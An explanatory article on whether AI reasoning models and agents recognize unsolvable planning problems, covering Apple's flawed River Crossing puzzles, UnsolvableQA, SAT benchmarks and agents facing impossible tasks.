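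## What did the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles show?

Valmeekam and colleagues deliberately made their Blocksworld goals impossible. In June 2025, researchers at Apple unintentionally gave reasoning models unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and scored the models as if solutions existed. The dispute that followed was partly about what the models had answered.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models on four puzzles that come in many sizes. In one of them, River Crossing, *N* actors, each with their own agent, must cross a river in a single boat that has *k* seats and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present, because each agent fears that a rival will poach their client. This rule applies on both banks and in the boat.

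With two pairs and a boat for two, five crossings are enough:

1. Actor 2 and agent 2 cross.
2. Agent 2 comes back.
3. Both agents cross.
4. Agent 1 comes back.
5. Actor 1 and agent 1 cross.

### How Apple scored the answers

The boat held two people in the puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in larger ones. Each model answered each puzzle 25 times. The prompt included the question "How should they cross the river?" and required a complete list of boatloads in the final answer. A program extracted the list and a simulator carried it out, so a single illegal crossing made the answer wrong.

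The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. Their accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and they made their first illegal crossing as early as the fourth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another. It solved the five-disk version almost every time, even though that takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

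### When everyone can cross

Whether the puzzle can be solved depends on the number of pairs and the size of the boat. If the boat holds two people, at most three pairs can cross. If it holds three, at most five pairs can cross, and if it holds four or more, any number can. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) takes these limits from earlier mathematical work.

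The proof that six pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat starts by counting the legal positions. If there are agents on both banks, every actor is near some agent and so must be with their own. Each bank then holds only complete pairs. If all the agents are on one bank, the actors can be anywhere. The proof can therefore ignore who is who and track only how many actors and agents are on the starting bank. These two numbers have 49 combinations, of which 19 are legal. Since the boat can be on either side, there are 38 states.

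In the table below, (4, 6) means four actors and six agents on the starting bank. The search works outward from the starting state, as it did for the two jugs, and lists each state when it first appears. The same numbers can appear twice because the boat may be on either bank.

| Crossings | Boat is at | New states (actors, agents on the starting bank) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting bank | (6, 6) |
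| 1 | far bank | (5, 6), (4, 6), (3, 6), (5, 5) |
| 2 | starting bank | (5, 6), (4, 6) |
| 3 | far bank | (2, 6), (1, 6), (4, 4) |
| 4 | starting bank | (3, 6), (2, 6), (5, 5) |
| 5 | far bank | (0, 6), (3, 3) |
| 6 | starting bank | (1, 6), (4, 4) |
| 7 | far bank | none |

The search stops after 17 states without reaching the goal, (0, 0). Any plan for the real puzzle would also be a path through these counts, so the real puzzle has no solution either.

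The table also shows where the group gets stuck. At most three agents can leave in the first boat that carries any, so at least three complete pairs stay behind. Someone then has to bring the boat back. Unless all the agents return, the boat must carry equal numbers of actors and agents, which means one pair because it has only three seats. That leaves at least four pairs on the starting bank, and getting the remaining agents across would take at least four seats.

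Five pairs can just get across in a boat that holds three. Three agents cross and leave two pairs behind, one pair returns, and the three agents now on the starting bank fit in the boat. Every plan for five pairs has to include this sequence. In general, *N* − *k* pairs stay behind, one pair returns, and the *N* − *k* + 1 agents then on the starting bank must fit in *k* seats. This gives *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1, so the maximum is three pairs for a boat of two and five for a boat of three.

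A boat for four removes the obstacle because two pairs can cross together. One pair then brings the boat back, and the group repeats this until everyone is across. Any number of pairs can cross this way, in 2*N* − 3 crossings.

The main text of Apple's paper assigns a three-person boat to every puzzle with more than three pairs, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. An early version of the appendix mentioned that boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs, and one reader wondered whether the larger ones had used a bigger boat. On the unsolvable puzzles, a model that wrote out the proof above could not have scored higher than one that listed random boatloads.

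### A comment, a reply and a replication

The best-known objection appeared within days, when Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing and wanted to list it as first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it. According to the comment, it was Lawsen who noticed the River Crossing mistake. Lawrence Chan raised the same problem in a separate critique, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*.

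Lawsen's comment went beyond the mathematics and claimed that the models received zeros "not for reasoning failures, but for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems." If this is true, Apple's data would include cases where a model recognized that a puzzle was unsolvable but was scored as failing.

Apple's researchers replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They limited the River Crossing analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. From six pairs on, they explained, the "optimal" boat capacity is four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it a poorer test of planning. They did not state that the removed puzzles were unsolvable. Their main defence was that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, long before the impossible cases began. Setting the randomness of DeepSeek R1's answers to zero did not prevent its collapse.

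That defence is valid but limited. Three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two, so failing that puzzle is a real planning failure, even after the impossible puzzles are removed. But the larger puzzles no longer count as evidence that the failure persists as the problem grows, because no planner could have solved them.

The number of pairs is also a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle, because the boat changes size partway through the series. Four pairs can cross in nine trips with a three-seat boat, while three pairs need eleven trips with a two-seat boat.

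In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each puzzle ten times, with boats for two, three or four people and between 2 and 100 pairs. The model easily solved the puzzles with two or four seats, including the one with 100 pairs. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and especially five pairs in a boat for three.

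Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats the model only needs to find the routine of sending two pairs over and one back, and repeat it for 197 crossings without losing count. Five pairs with three seats need only 11 crossings, but every solution must pass through the bottleneck described above. Three pairs with two seats have a similar bottleneck, but the model solved that puzzle, perhaps because it is a classic whose solution is widely available.

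The replication weakens Apple's broader conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had mostly failed, so not all reasoning models of the time failed on it. But the two studies used different models and slightly different prompts, and ten attempts per puzzle give only a rough success rate.

The study provides no evidence about whether models can detect unsolvable puzzles, because the researchers left all of them out. Their discussion also shows how easy such puzzles are to overlook. They state the solvability condition correctly, but later describe puzzles with three seats and more than five pairs as having "a broader solution space", when these puzzles have no solution.

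### Did any model answer that the puzzle was impossible?

The scoring error follows from the mathematics and from Apple's description of the experiment. Showing that models recognized the impossibility would require an answer in which a model wrote that the puzzle was impossible, and Lawsen quotes none. The comment's only quotation from a model comes from someone else's test on the Tower of Hanoi, where the model wrote that it would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. Lawsen's own experiments were also on the Tower of Hanoi. The only River Crossing reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues print is for two pairs.

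Apple's procedure gives a reason to doubt the claim. Before the analysis, the researchers kept only answers that followed the requested format, which included a sequence of moves. If the filter worked as described, it removed any answer that consisted only of "this is impossible", and the paper doesn't report how many answers were removed or what they contained. The zeros went to answers that contained a list of boatloads, and on these puzzles every complete list is an invalid plan. Some of those answers may also have included a remark that no solution existed.

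So the models' detection rate on these puzzles is unknown. Apple in effect tested detection by giving each model 25 attempts at each impossible puzzle, and someone could still calculate the rate from the unfiltered answers.

Lawsen soon stopped defending the comment. The technology news site The Decoder reported that he called it a joke filled with errors, never meant as a genuine rebuttal, and was surprised by how far it spread. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (2025), a thread on the social network Bluesky, quotes him saying he intended "obvious satire". The thread also correctly notes that the impossible puzzle was a real fault in Apple's paper. The proof that the puzzle has no solution holds regardless of who pointed out the fault or why. The claim about recognition had no independent support, and many readers encountered both points in the same paragraph.

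Shorter reasoning cannot show that a model has discovered that no plan exists. Apple found that models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that a model implicitly considers the task infeasible. But the same drop occurs on the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, so the model may just have given up.

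Even an explicit answer of "impossible" would be hard to interpret without the same model's answers to solvable puzzles. In the two-pair example that Apple printed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly rejected three legal positions as breaking the rule. It then chose a plan whose third crossing left actor 1 with agent 2 while agent 1 was on the other bank, and described the plan as meeting every requirement. The prompt had included a correct solution for two pairs to illustrate the format.

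A model that makes both kinds of mistake could call the six-pair puzzle impossible because it had wrongly rejected legal crossings. The verdict would be right, but the same reasoning would lead the model to call solvable puzzles with two or three pairs impossible too. During the same debate, at least one model did declare a solvable puzzle impossible when it could answer only in text, then solved it once it was allowed to use tools.

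### Checking the puzzles before scoring the models

Apple could have found the mistake with a short program. The counting argument leaves 6*N* + 2 legal states, so a complete search checks at most 38 states for six pairs and 602 for a hundred. Researchers should run a search like this before testing any models, because a low score looks the same whether the problem was too hard or had no solution. Lawsen also recommended this check, which is probably the comment's most useful suggestion.

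At least one later benchmark includes a check for solvability. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's four puzzles and searched for solutions before building their data set. They found the same limits, at most three pairs with a two-person boat and five with a three-person boat, and confirmed that a four-person boat works for any number of pairs up to ten.

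A T5 model with 60 million parameters and a GPT-2 model with 124 million solved none of the River Crossing puzzles, even after training on them. Both models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about reasoning models.

More recently, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six larger models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable, while the other four, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.2, often broke down between the second and sixth levels. The strongest models of late 2025 were therefore much better at finding crossings than the ones Apple tested.

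The meaning of the breakdowns is less clear. Utsho and colleagues do not give the number of pairs and seats at each level. They state when their water-jug puzzles have a solution, but describe no solvability check for River Crossing. Any puzzle that a model passed must have been solvable, because the validator accepts only a complete legal crossing, but readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the puzzles that every model failed had a solution.

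Like Apple's, their scoring also gives no credit for recognizing that a puzzle is impossible. An answer passes if it is a valid solution, fails if it breaks a rule, and counts as a "collapse", the worst label, if it contains no complete solution that the program can read. If any of the puzzles were impossible, an answer that correctly said so would have been labeled a collapse, just like one that stops halfway.

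Solvability checks do not fix this if researchers use them only to discard impossible puzzles. The remaining test is fair to planners, but it never gives a model the chance to report that no plan exists. To measure that ability, researchers need to keep some impossible puzzles, tell the model that "no solution" is a permitted answer, and give credit when it is correct. They also need solvable puzzles of similar size, so that a model loses credit for wrongly calling a puzzle impossible. Several later puzzle sets work this way. River Crossing suits this kind of test because one more seat in the boat can make a puzzle solvable. Six pairs can cross in a boat that holds four people but not in one that holds three.

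## Do newer reasoning models recognize impossible puzzles?

Reasoning models have become far better at finding plans since o1-preview. The updated version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested seven language models and three classical planners on 360 newly generated problems from eight planning domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245 of them. The best classical planner solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved none. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while the ones o1-preview had done well on had at most five.

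The study provides no evidence about whether models can recognize unsolvable problems. Corrêa and colleagues don't say whether all 360 problems have plans. At least 289 do, since the best results in each domain add up to that number, and the rest may just have been too hard for every system tested. Even if some had no plan, a model that correctly reported this would have received no credit, because the prompt asked for "only the plan" and only valid plans counted.

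Other recent work on planning has the same gap. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 often finds the shortest possible plan even for complex Blocksworld problems, but this result is again about solving problems rather than recognizing unsolvable ones. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses only solvable problems. Most of the evidence on whether newer models can detect unsolvable problems comes from puzzles and logical formulas instead.

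### Puzzles with "unsolvable" as an allowed answer

UnsolvableQA, which Peng and colleagues presented in December 2025, has a test set of 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. The instructions told each model to answer "unsolvable" if it believed a problem had no solution, and "beyond my capabilities" if it was still confused after long reasoning. In the Blocksworld test, o1-preview had no approved way to report an impossible problem.

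Most of the problems are puzzles of four kinds, and a program checked each puzzle for solutions:

| Puzzle | Task | Why the unsolvable ones have no solution | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Get from the start to the exit | An obstacle blocks a junction that every route uses | Search of all reachable squares |
| Hamiltonian path or cycle | Visit every point of a network exactly once (a cycle also returns to the start) | The network has dead ends, a bottleneck or separate parts | SAT solver |
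| Game24 | Combine a few numbers by arithmetic to make 24 | No combination of the numbers gives 24 | Every possible expression |
| Hitori | Shade squares of a number grid until no row or column repeats an unshaded number | The numbers force a conflict between the rules | Constraint solver |

Mazes are planning problems in the strict sense, with positions as states and steps as actions. One can also rewrite Hamiltonian paths and Game24 as planning problems. Hitori is further from planning because the order of shading doesn't matter.

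The labels are reliable only if the programs that check the puzzles are. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24, because 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. But a computer cannot store 8 ÷ 3 exactly as a decimal, so a program that rounds may get 23.99999 and label the puzzle unsolvable. Peng and colleagues used exact fractions to avoid this.

Some of the impossible puzzles require a short proof. Hitori has two further rules: shaded squares may not share a side, and the unshaded squares must all be connected. In one 4 × 4 grid, the top row reads 4, 2, 3, 3 and the right-hand column reads 3, 2, 2, 2 from top to bottom. Only one of the three 2s can stay unshaded, and two adjacent 2s can't both be shaded, so the player must shade the first and third. The 3 in the corner touches the first of these, so it must stay unshaded. The player must then shade the other 3 in the top row, which cuts the corner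 off from the rest of the grid. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, gave essentially this argument, which is correct.

The table gives the percentage of solvable problems that each model solved, followed by its detection rate:

| Problems | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, easy | 99.0 / 94.6 | 100.0 / 98.9 | 95.0 / 100.0 |
| Mazes, hard | 96.0 / 91.0 | 98.0 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 94.0 |
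| Hamiltonian paths | 100.0 / 90.0 | 84.0 / 96.0 | 50.0 / 86.0 |
| Hamiltonian cycles | 100.0 / 98.0 | 83.5 / 94.0 | 8.3 / 82.0 |
| Game24 | 94.0 / 94.0 | 98.0 / 77.5 | 14.0 / 50.0 |
| Hitori | 98.0 / 100.0 | 70.0 / 86.0 | 6.0 / 12.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 95.0 / 21.2 | 85.0 / 40.3 | 61.7 / 42.5 |
| Average of the seven rows | 97.4 / 84.1 | 88.4 / 84.4 | 45.9 / 66.6 |

All three models detected more than 90% of the impossible mazes. On the other puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro never fell below 90%, while GPT-5.1 ranged from 12% on Hitori to 86% on Hamiltonian paths. GPT-5.1 was run at "low effort", a setting that makes it reason less before it answers, so its results may greatly understate what it can do with more time. Most rows include only about 50 unsolvable problems, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

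Peng and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates. But each false alarm counts as a failure on a solvable problem, so a model's false-alarm rate can't be higher than its failure rate on solvable problems, which is 2.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models therefore answered "unsolvable" far more often for unsolvable problems than for solvable ones.

For GPT-5.1, the ceiling is 54.1%, which is too high to be much use. On Hamiltonian cycles, the model failed 91.7% of the solvable problems and detected 82% of the unsolvable ones. A program that randomly labeled about four in five networks "unsolvable" could produce the same results. Random labeling can't explain GPT-5.1's results on mazes, because it solved at least 86% of the solvable ones.

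### When detecting is easier than solving

Peng and colleagues also tested the models on the eight-tile sliding puzzle, where half of all arrangements cannot be put in order. Gemini 3 Pro solved 43.6% of the solvable puzzles but detected 97% of the unsolvable ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 40.2% and detected 79%, and GPT-5.1 solved 28.9% and detected 98%.

This is the reverse of o1-preview's performance on Blocksworld, where it solved nearly every problem but missed most of the contradictions. The likely reason is that the odd-or-even count described earlier is quick to do, whereas a solution can take as many as 31 moves. Even if all of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on solvable puzzles were false alarms, its detection rate would be about 40 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate.

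So a model's ability to solve a type of puzzle is a poor predictor of whether it can detect impossible ones. The models' ranking changed again on zebra puzzles, which involve using a list of clues to match people with houses, pets and so on. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 91% of the contradictory puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro detected 74%.

### Contradictory mathematics problems

The three models detected unsolvable problems in UnsolvableQA least often when the problems were adapted from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. Their average detection rate on these problems was about 35%. To make a problem unsolvable, DeepSeek's reasoning model first had to solve the original. It then planned a contradiction, and a language model rewrote the question to include it.

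One of the originals takes the largest four-digit number *N* such that changing any one of its digits to 1 makes it divisible by 7. It asks for *Q* + *R*, where *Q* is the thousands digit of *N* and *R* is the number formed by the other three digits. *N* is 5694, so the answer is 5 + 694 = 699. The unsolvable version adds the condition that *N* and *Q* + *R* must leave the same remainder when divided by 7, which fails because 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6.

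Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the ordinary problems but detected only about 10 of the 47 contradictory ones. In a problem like this one, the contradiction appears only after the model has found *N*, so a model that stops there and reports 699 will miss it. A model may also have learned the original answer from its training text. Peng and colleagues don't test either explanation.

The labels here are also less certain, because no program can check such problems. Language models judged whether each one was contradictory, and the researchers then checked the final test set by hand.

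Leaving out competition mathematics, which is not planning, changes the overall results. The average detection rate on the other six sets is 94.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 70.7% for GPT-5.1.

### SAT or UNSAT?

To check the Hamiltonian puzzles, Peng and colleagues turned each one into a logical formula, with a variable for every statement of the form "point *v* comes at position *i*". The same method works for planning problems, with statements such as "this action happens at step *i*". The formula is SAT if a plan of the chosen length exists and UNSAT if none does. An UNSAT result is a narrower claim than "no plan exists" because it covers only that length, but both claims require ruling out every candidate plan.

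A formula of this kind is a list of conditions, called clauses, that must all be true. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, give a small example about musicians:

1. Carol plays rock.
2. Carol doesn't play rock, or Bob plays jazz.
3. Bob doesn't play jazz, or Alice plays jazz.
4. Alice doesn't play jazz.

The first two clauses imply that Bob plays jazz. The third then implies that Alice does too, which contradicts the fourth, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

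SATBench has 2,100 such stories, and the hard ones have 31 to 50 clauses. On the hard ones, the 22 models that Wei and colleagues tested correctly answered 67.3% of the SAT stories and 39.3% of the UNSAT ones, compared with 50% on each for random guessing.

That average includes many small models and many without reasoning training, and it hides large differences:

| Model | Hard SAT stories | Hard UNSAT stories |
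|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |

GPT-4o's two figures add up to exactly 100%. If it always gave one of the two answers, it answered "SAT" to 81.1% of the SAT stories and 81.1% of the others, so its answers on hard stories were no evidence of whether a story was SAT. DeepSeek R1 slightly favored the opposite answer, so a preference for "SAT" is common but not universal.

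An earlier comparison, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), also found R1 well ahead of models without reasoning training. It used logical formulas with at most ten variables, and R1 was more accurate on the hardest of these than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others were on the easy ones. But the paper also includes a case in which R1 classified a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable, which is the same kind of error as calling a solvable puzzle impossible.

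### How guessing inflates accuracy

Suppose a model answers "SAT" nine times in ten without reading the formula. On a test with 90 SAT formulas and 10 UNSAT ones, it gets 81 of the first group and one of the second right, for an accuracy of 82%. The same model would do much worse on other mixes:

| Test of 100 formulas | Correct on SAT | Correct on UNSAT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 SAT, 10 UNSAT | 81 | 1 | 82% |
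| 50 SAT, 50 UNSAT | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 SAT, 90 UNSAT | 9 | 9 | 18% |

Its detection rate is 10% in all three tests. Only the mix of formulas has changed.

This happens in practice because random formulas are rarely split evenly between satisfiable (SAT) and unsatisfiable (UNSAT). If each clause has three parts, nearly all large random formulas with far fewer than 4.26 clauses per variable are SAT, and nearly all with far more are UNSAT. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested models on formulas with 75 variables on both sides of this threshold. At 3.5 clauses per variable, most models were almost always right. At five or more, most models' accuracy fell towards zero because they kept answering "SAT". Only GPT-5's answers shifted steadily towards "UNSAT", as they should have, but the shift was too gradual.

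Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage with matched pairs. They started from an UNSAT formula, made it SAT with one small edit, such as deleting a clause or reversing one part of a clause, and confirmed the result with a SAT solver. A model scores a point only if it gets both formulas in the pair right. The model that says "SAT" nine times in ten would get both right in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs, and independent guessing cannot average more than 25%.

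The pair score is lower than accuracy even for an unbiased model. In a test on graph colouring, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and a pair score of 60%. Two independent answers that are each right 77% of the time will both be right 59% of the time, so the lower score is expected from ordinary mistakes, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that accuracy overstates GPT-5's reasoning.

### Larger formulas

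The reasoning models did better than the others on formulas with three-part clauses, but all the models got worse as the formulas grew. At 25 variables, GPT-5 got both answers right in 79% of pairs. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 20% on this measure, although their accuracy was around 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that detection of UNSAT formulas dropped sharply from 25 variables on, a size that SAT solvers handle easily.

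At 50 variables, GPT-5 finished only about a fifth of its runs before the time limit, and its pair score on those was 35%. That score is only a rough indication because it comes from so few runs. The timeouts matter too, because a model that runs out of time has not recognized that a puzzle is impossible.

GPT-5 also did much worse when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same formulas as network puzzles, in which the solver must decide whether a given number of points is enough to touch every line in a network. Each puzzle has the same answer as the original formula, but GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. The translation may partly explain the drop, because the usual method turns a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network with 320 points. A planning problem can also grow like this when described in a less convenient form.

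Detection fell as formulas grew, even for a much easier type. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas in which each clause has only two parts. A clause such as "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so the clauses form chains of implications. Such a formula is UNSAT exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true leads to the conclusion that it is false, and vice versa. A computer can check this quickly even for very large formulas.

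The researchers tested seven open-weight models. The detection rates of four of them on UNSAT formulas were:

| Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B | Phi-4-reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 81.7% | 56.7% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 76.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

The models failed for different reasons. Llama, which lacks reasoning training, misclassified 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable, compared with 33.3% for Phi-4-reasoning and 10.5% for Qwen3-Next. Some of Phi-4-reasoning's other failures were answers that hit the length limit, which the researchers counted as wrong.

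Each figure in the table comes from ten formulas in six wordings. All six follow fixed templates, such as rules about which rooms are lit. When a language model turned the clauses into detective or spy stories instead, performance fell by about 25 percentage points. People rarely describe a real task as a list of clauses, so the template results may overstate performance on everyday requests.

### Asking for evidence

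Es-sebbani and colleagues also required a model that answered "yes" to supply an assignment of true and false to the variables, which a program then checked. Many correct "yes" answers came without a valid assignment. In one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B answered "yes" every time and Qwen3-Next did so 98.3% of the time, but each gave a valid assignment in only 8.3% of cases. Wei and colleagues found a smaller gap in SATBench, where o4-mini correctly judged 95% of the SAT stories but justified its answer correctly for only 73.2%.

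A correct "SAT" is therefore weak evidence that a model found a solution. A correct "UNSAT" could also be weak evidence that it found a contradiction, but Es-sebbani and colleagues didn't ask models to support that answer. They could have asked for the two chains of implications, which for two-part clauses form a short proof that a program can check, much like an unsolvability certificate. Without that check, the detection rates above may include lucky guesses.

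UnsolvableQA has the same weakness. A model gets credit for answering "unsolvable" whatever its reasoning, so a wrong argument counts as much as DeepSeek-V3.2's correct proof about the Hitori corner.

### Blocksworld again

None of these studies repeats the 2024 test on Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals, in which o1-preview recognized 27% as unsolvable. The puzzle and formula studies cover Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 at low effort and various older or smaller models. They report no detection rates for models released in 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best planner in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reported only 32 detections in 360 attempts at unsolvable planning tasks, but their models included GPT-4o, released in 2024.

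There are reasons to expect a current model to do much better than o1-preview on those Blocksworld problems. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often takes every tower apart and then builds the goal from the bottom up. If the goal has *c* on *d* and *d* on *c*, neither block can go at the bottom, so a model using this method reaches the contradiction as soon as it starts building that tower.

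Random names would probably also be less of an obstacle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with them, down from 245, and its reasoning showed that it regularly recognized Blocksworld from the structure of the rules alone. A model that does this can use what it knows about real blocks, which the obfuscation was meant to prevent. The obfuscated problems are therefore a weaker test of reasoning from the rules than they were in 2024.

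The mathematics results, however, suggest that newer models can still fail to recognize impossible problems. Like the unsolvable Blocksworld problems, the contradictory competition problems were made by taking a solvable problem and adding something that conflicts with it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the ordinary competition problems but failed to recognize nearly four in five of the contradictory ones, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "unsolvable".

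Only rerunning the Blocksworld test on newer models can answer this question. Ideally, the rerun would use both the original prompt and one that, like UnsolvableQA's, lets models answer that no solution exists.

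## Do agents stop when a task cannot be done?

Most of the models in the previous sections only wrote answers, so an invalid plan for a puzzle lost them a point and had no other effect. An agent is a model that can also act, by calling tools such as a search engine, a payment service or a computer's mouse and keyboard. If it doesn't notice that a task is impossible, it may carry out part of the task before getting stuck.

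Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference, but every hotel in the town is full. An agent that books the flight first may buy a ticket that nobody can use, when it could have checked the hotels and reported the problem before spending any money.

### Planning first and acting step by step

An agent can plan the whole sequence of actions before taking any of them, or it can act step by step, choosing each action after seeing the result of the previous one. In ReAct, a common step-by-step design, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and makes one tool call per turn.

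Acting step by step helps when the description is incomplete or something unexpected happens, because the agent can look around and adjust. But it can also make it harder to notice that a task is impossible. In the earlier problem of the van with fuel for two roads, driving to the northern town is a reasonable first step, but the agent has to plan the whole trip to see that the van can't then reach the southern town.

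In principle, an agent that acts step by step can always plan first. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove a version of this for their test environment. An agent can read the complete task with four calls that change nothing, then work out a full plan privately and either carry it out or declare the task unsolvable. If it has enough calls left, it can do at least as well as a model that only writes plans. So when an agent does worse, the environment is not the cause.

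### Ten unsolvable tasks with hidden PDDL models

That environment comes from an October 2026 study led by researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Its 50 tasks include the ten unsolvable ones described earlier and cover Blocksworld, Logistics, a robot with two grippers, network servers and hospital beds. The models saw only an English description of each task, and a validator checked every action against a hidden PDDL model.

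In the planning-first half of the experiment, a model returned either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". In the other half, it could call tools to inspect or change the state. An action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt immediately, because such an action might be unsafe or illegal in a real system. The agents' instructions included this rule, advice to check the state when unsure, and directions for declaring a task unsolvable.

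| | Planning first | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at unsolvable tasks | 240 | 120 |
| Detections | 22 (9.2%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |

Overall, the models detected 32 of 360 unsolvable tasks (8.9%). They wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts, so their "unsolvable" answers were nearly always correct.

Of the 22 detections in the planning-first half, 13 came from a single task, in which the robot's grippers can never pick up a ball. On the other nine tasks, the models made nine detections in 216 attempts, or about 4%.

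When agents acting step by step did not recognize that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten of their attempts ended in a forbidden action. About two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended the same way, so the problem was not specific to unsolvable tasks. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all, they never checked it.

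The rule about forbidden actions may also have lowered the detection rate, because the agents had no chance to use anything they learned from attempting one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that merely reporting forbidden actions would have favoured the agents.

Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed every proposed action and could reject it, did not help. Agents with a critic never detected that the task was impossible in 40 attempts, while plain ReAct agents did so in five of 40. The critic had only the information available to the agent and could not inspect the state itself.

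All these results come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models. The researchers chose models without reasoning training because they were testing prompting methods that others had developed for such models. The 8.9% detection rate is therefore a baseline from an older generation of models and doesn't show how well current reasoning models do. Each model also attempted each task only once with each method.

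### Missing tools, facts and images

Dagan, Keller and Lascarides had already included some impossible tasks in Plancraft, a 2024 test in which agents craft objects in the video game Minecraft. A task is impossible if, for example, the agent lacks an ingredient and cannot make it from anything available.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, cover a wider range of requests. From 100 ordinary tasks they made 400 impossible ones of four kinds, and then measured how often models refused to plan. The table gives the refusal rates in percent for five of the twelve models:

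| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Removed tools | Missing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

The cases with contradictory constraints are easier than the name suggests. In one, the user asks the agent to save a setting in an online store, says it must verify the change with a particular tool, and then mentions that this tool is out of service. The instructions for writing these cases required an explicit statement that the task could not be completed without the missing tool or data, so a model only had to accept what the user told it. GPT-5 still failed to refuse in one case out of five.

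The missing-information cases are underspecified rather than unsolvable. In one, the user asks the agent to update an online profile with a phrase "that I mentioned in our phone call earlier", and the agent would have to ask what the phrase was.

For the missing-image cases, Sun and colleagues deleted the picture or screenshot and left the request unchanged. GPT-5 refused 89% of these requests and Gemini 3 Pro refused 16%, although Gemini 3 Pro planned better than GPT-5 on some of the benchmark's other tests.

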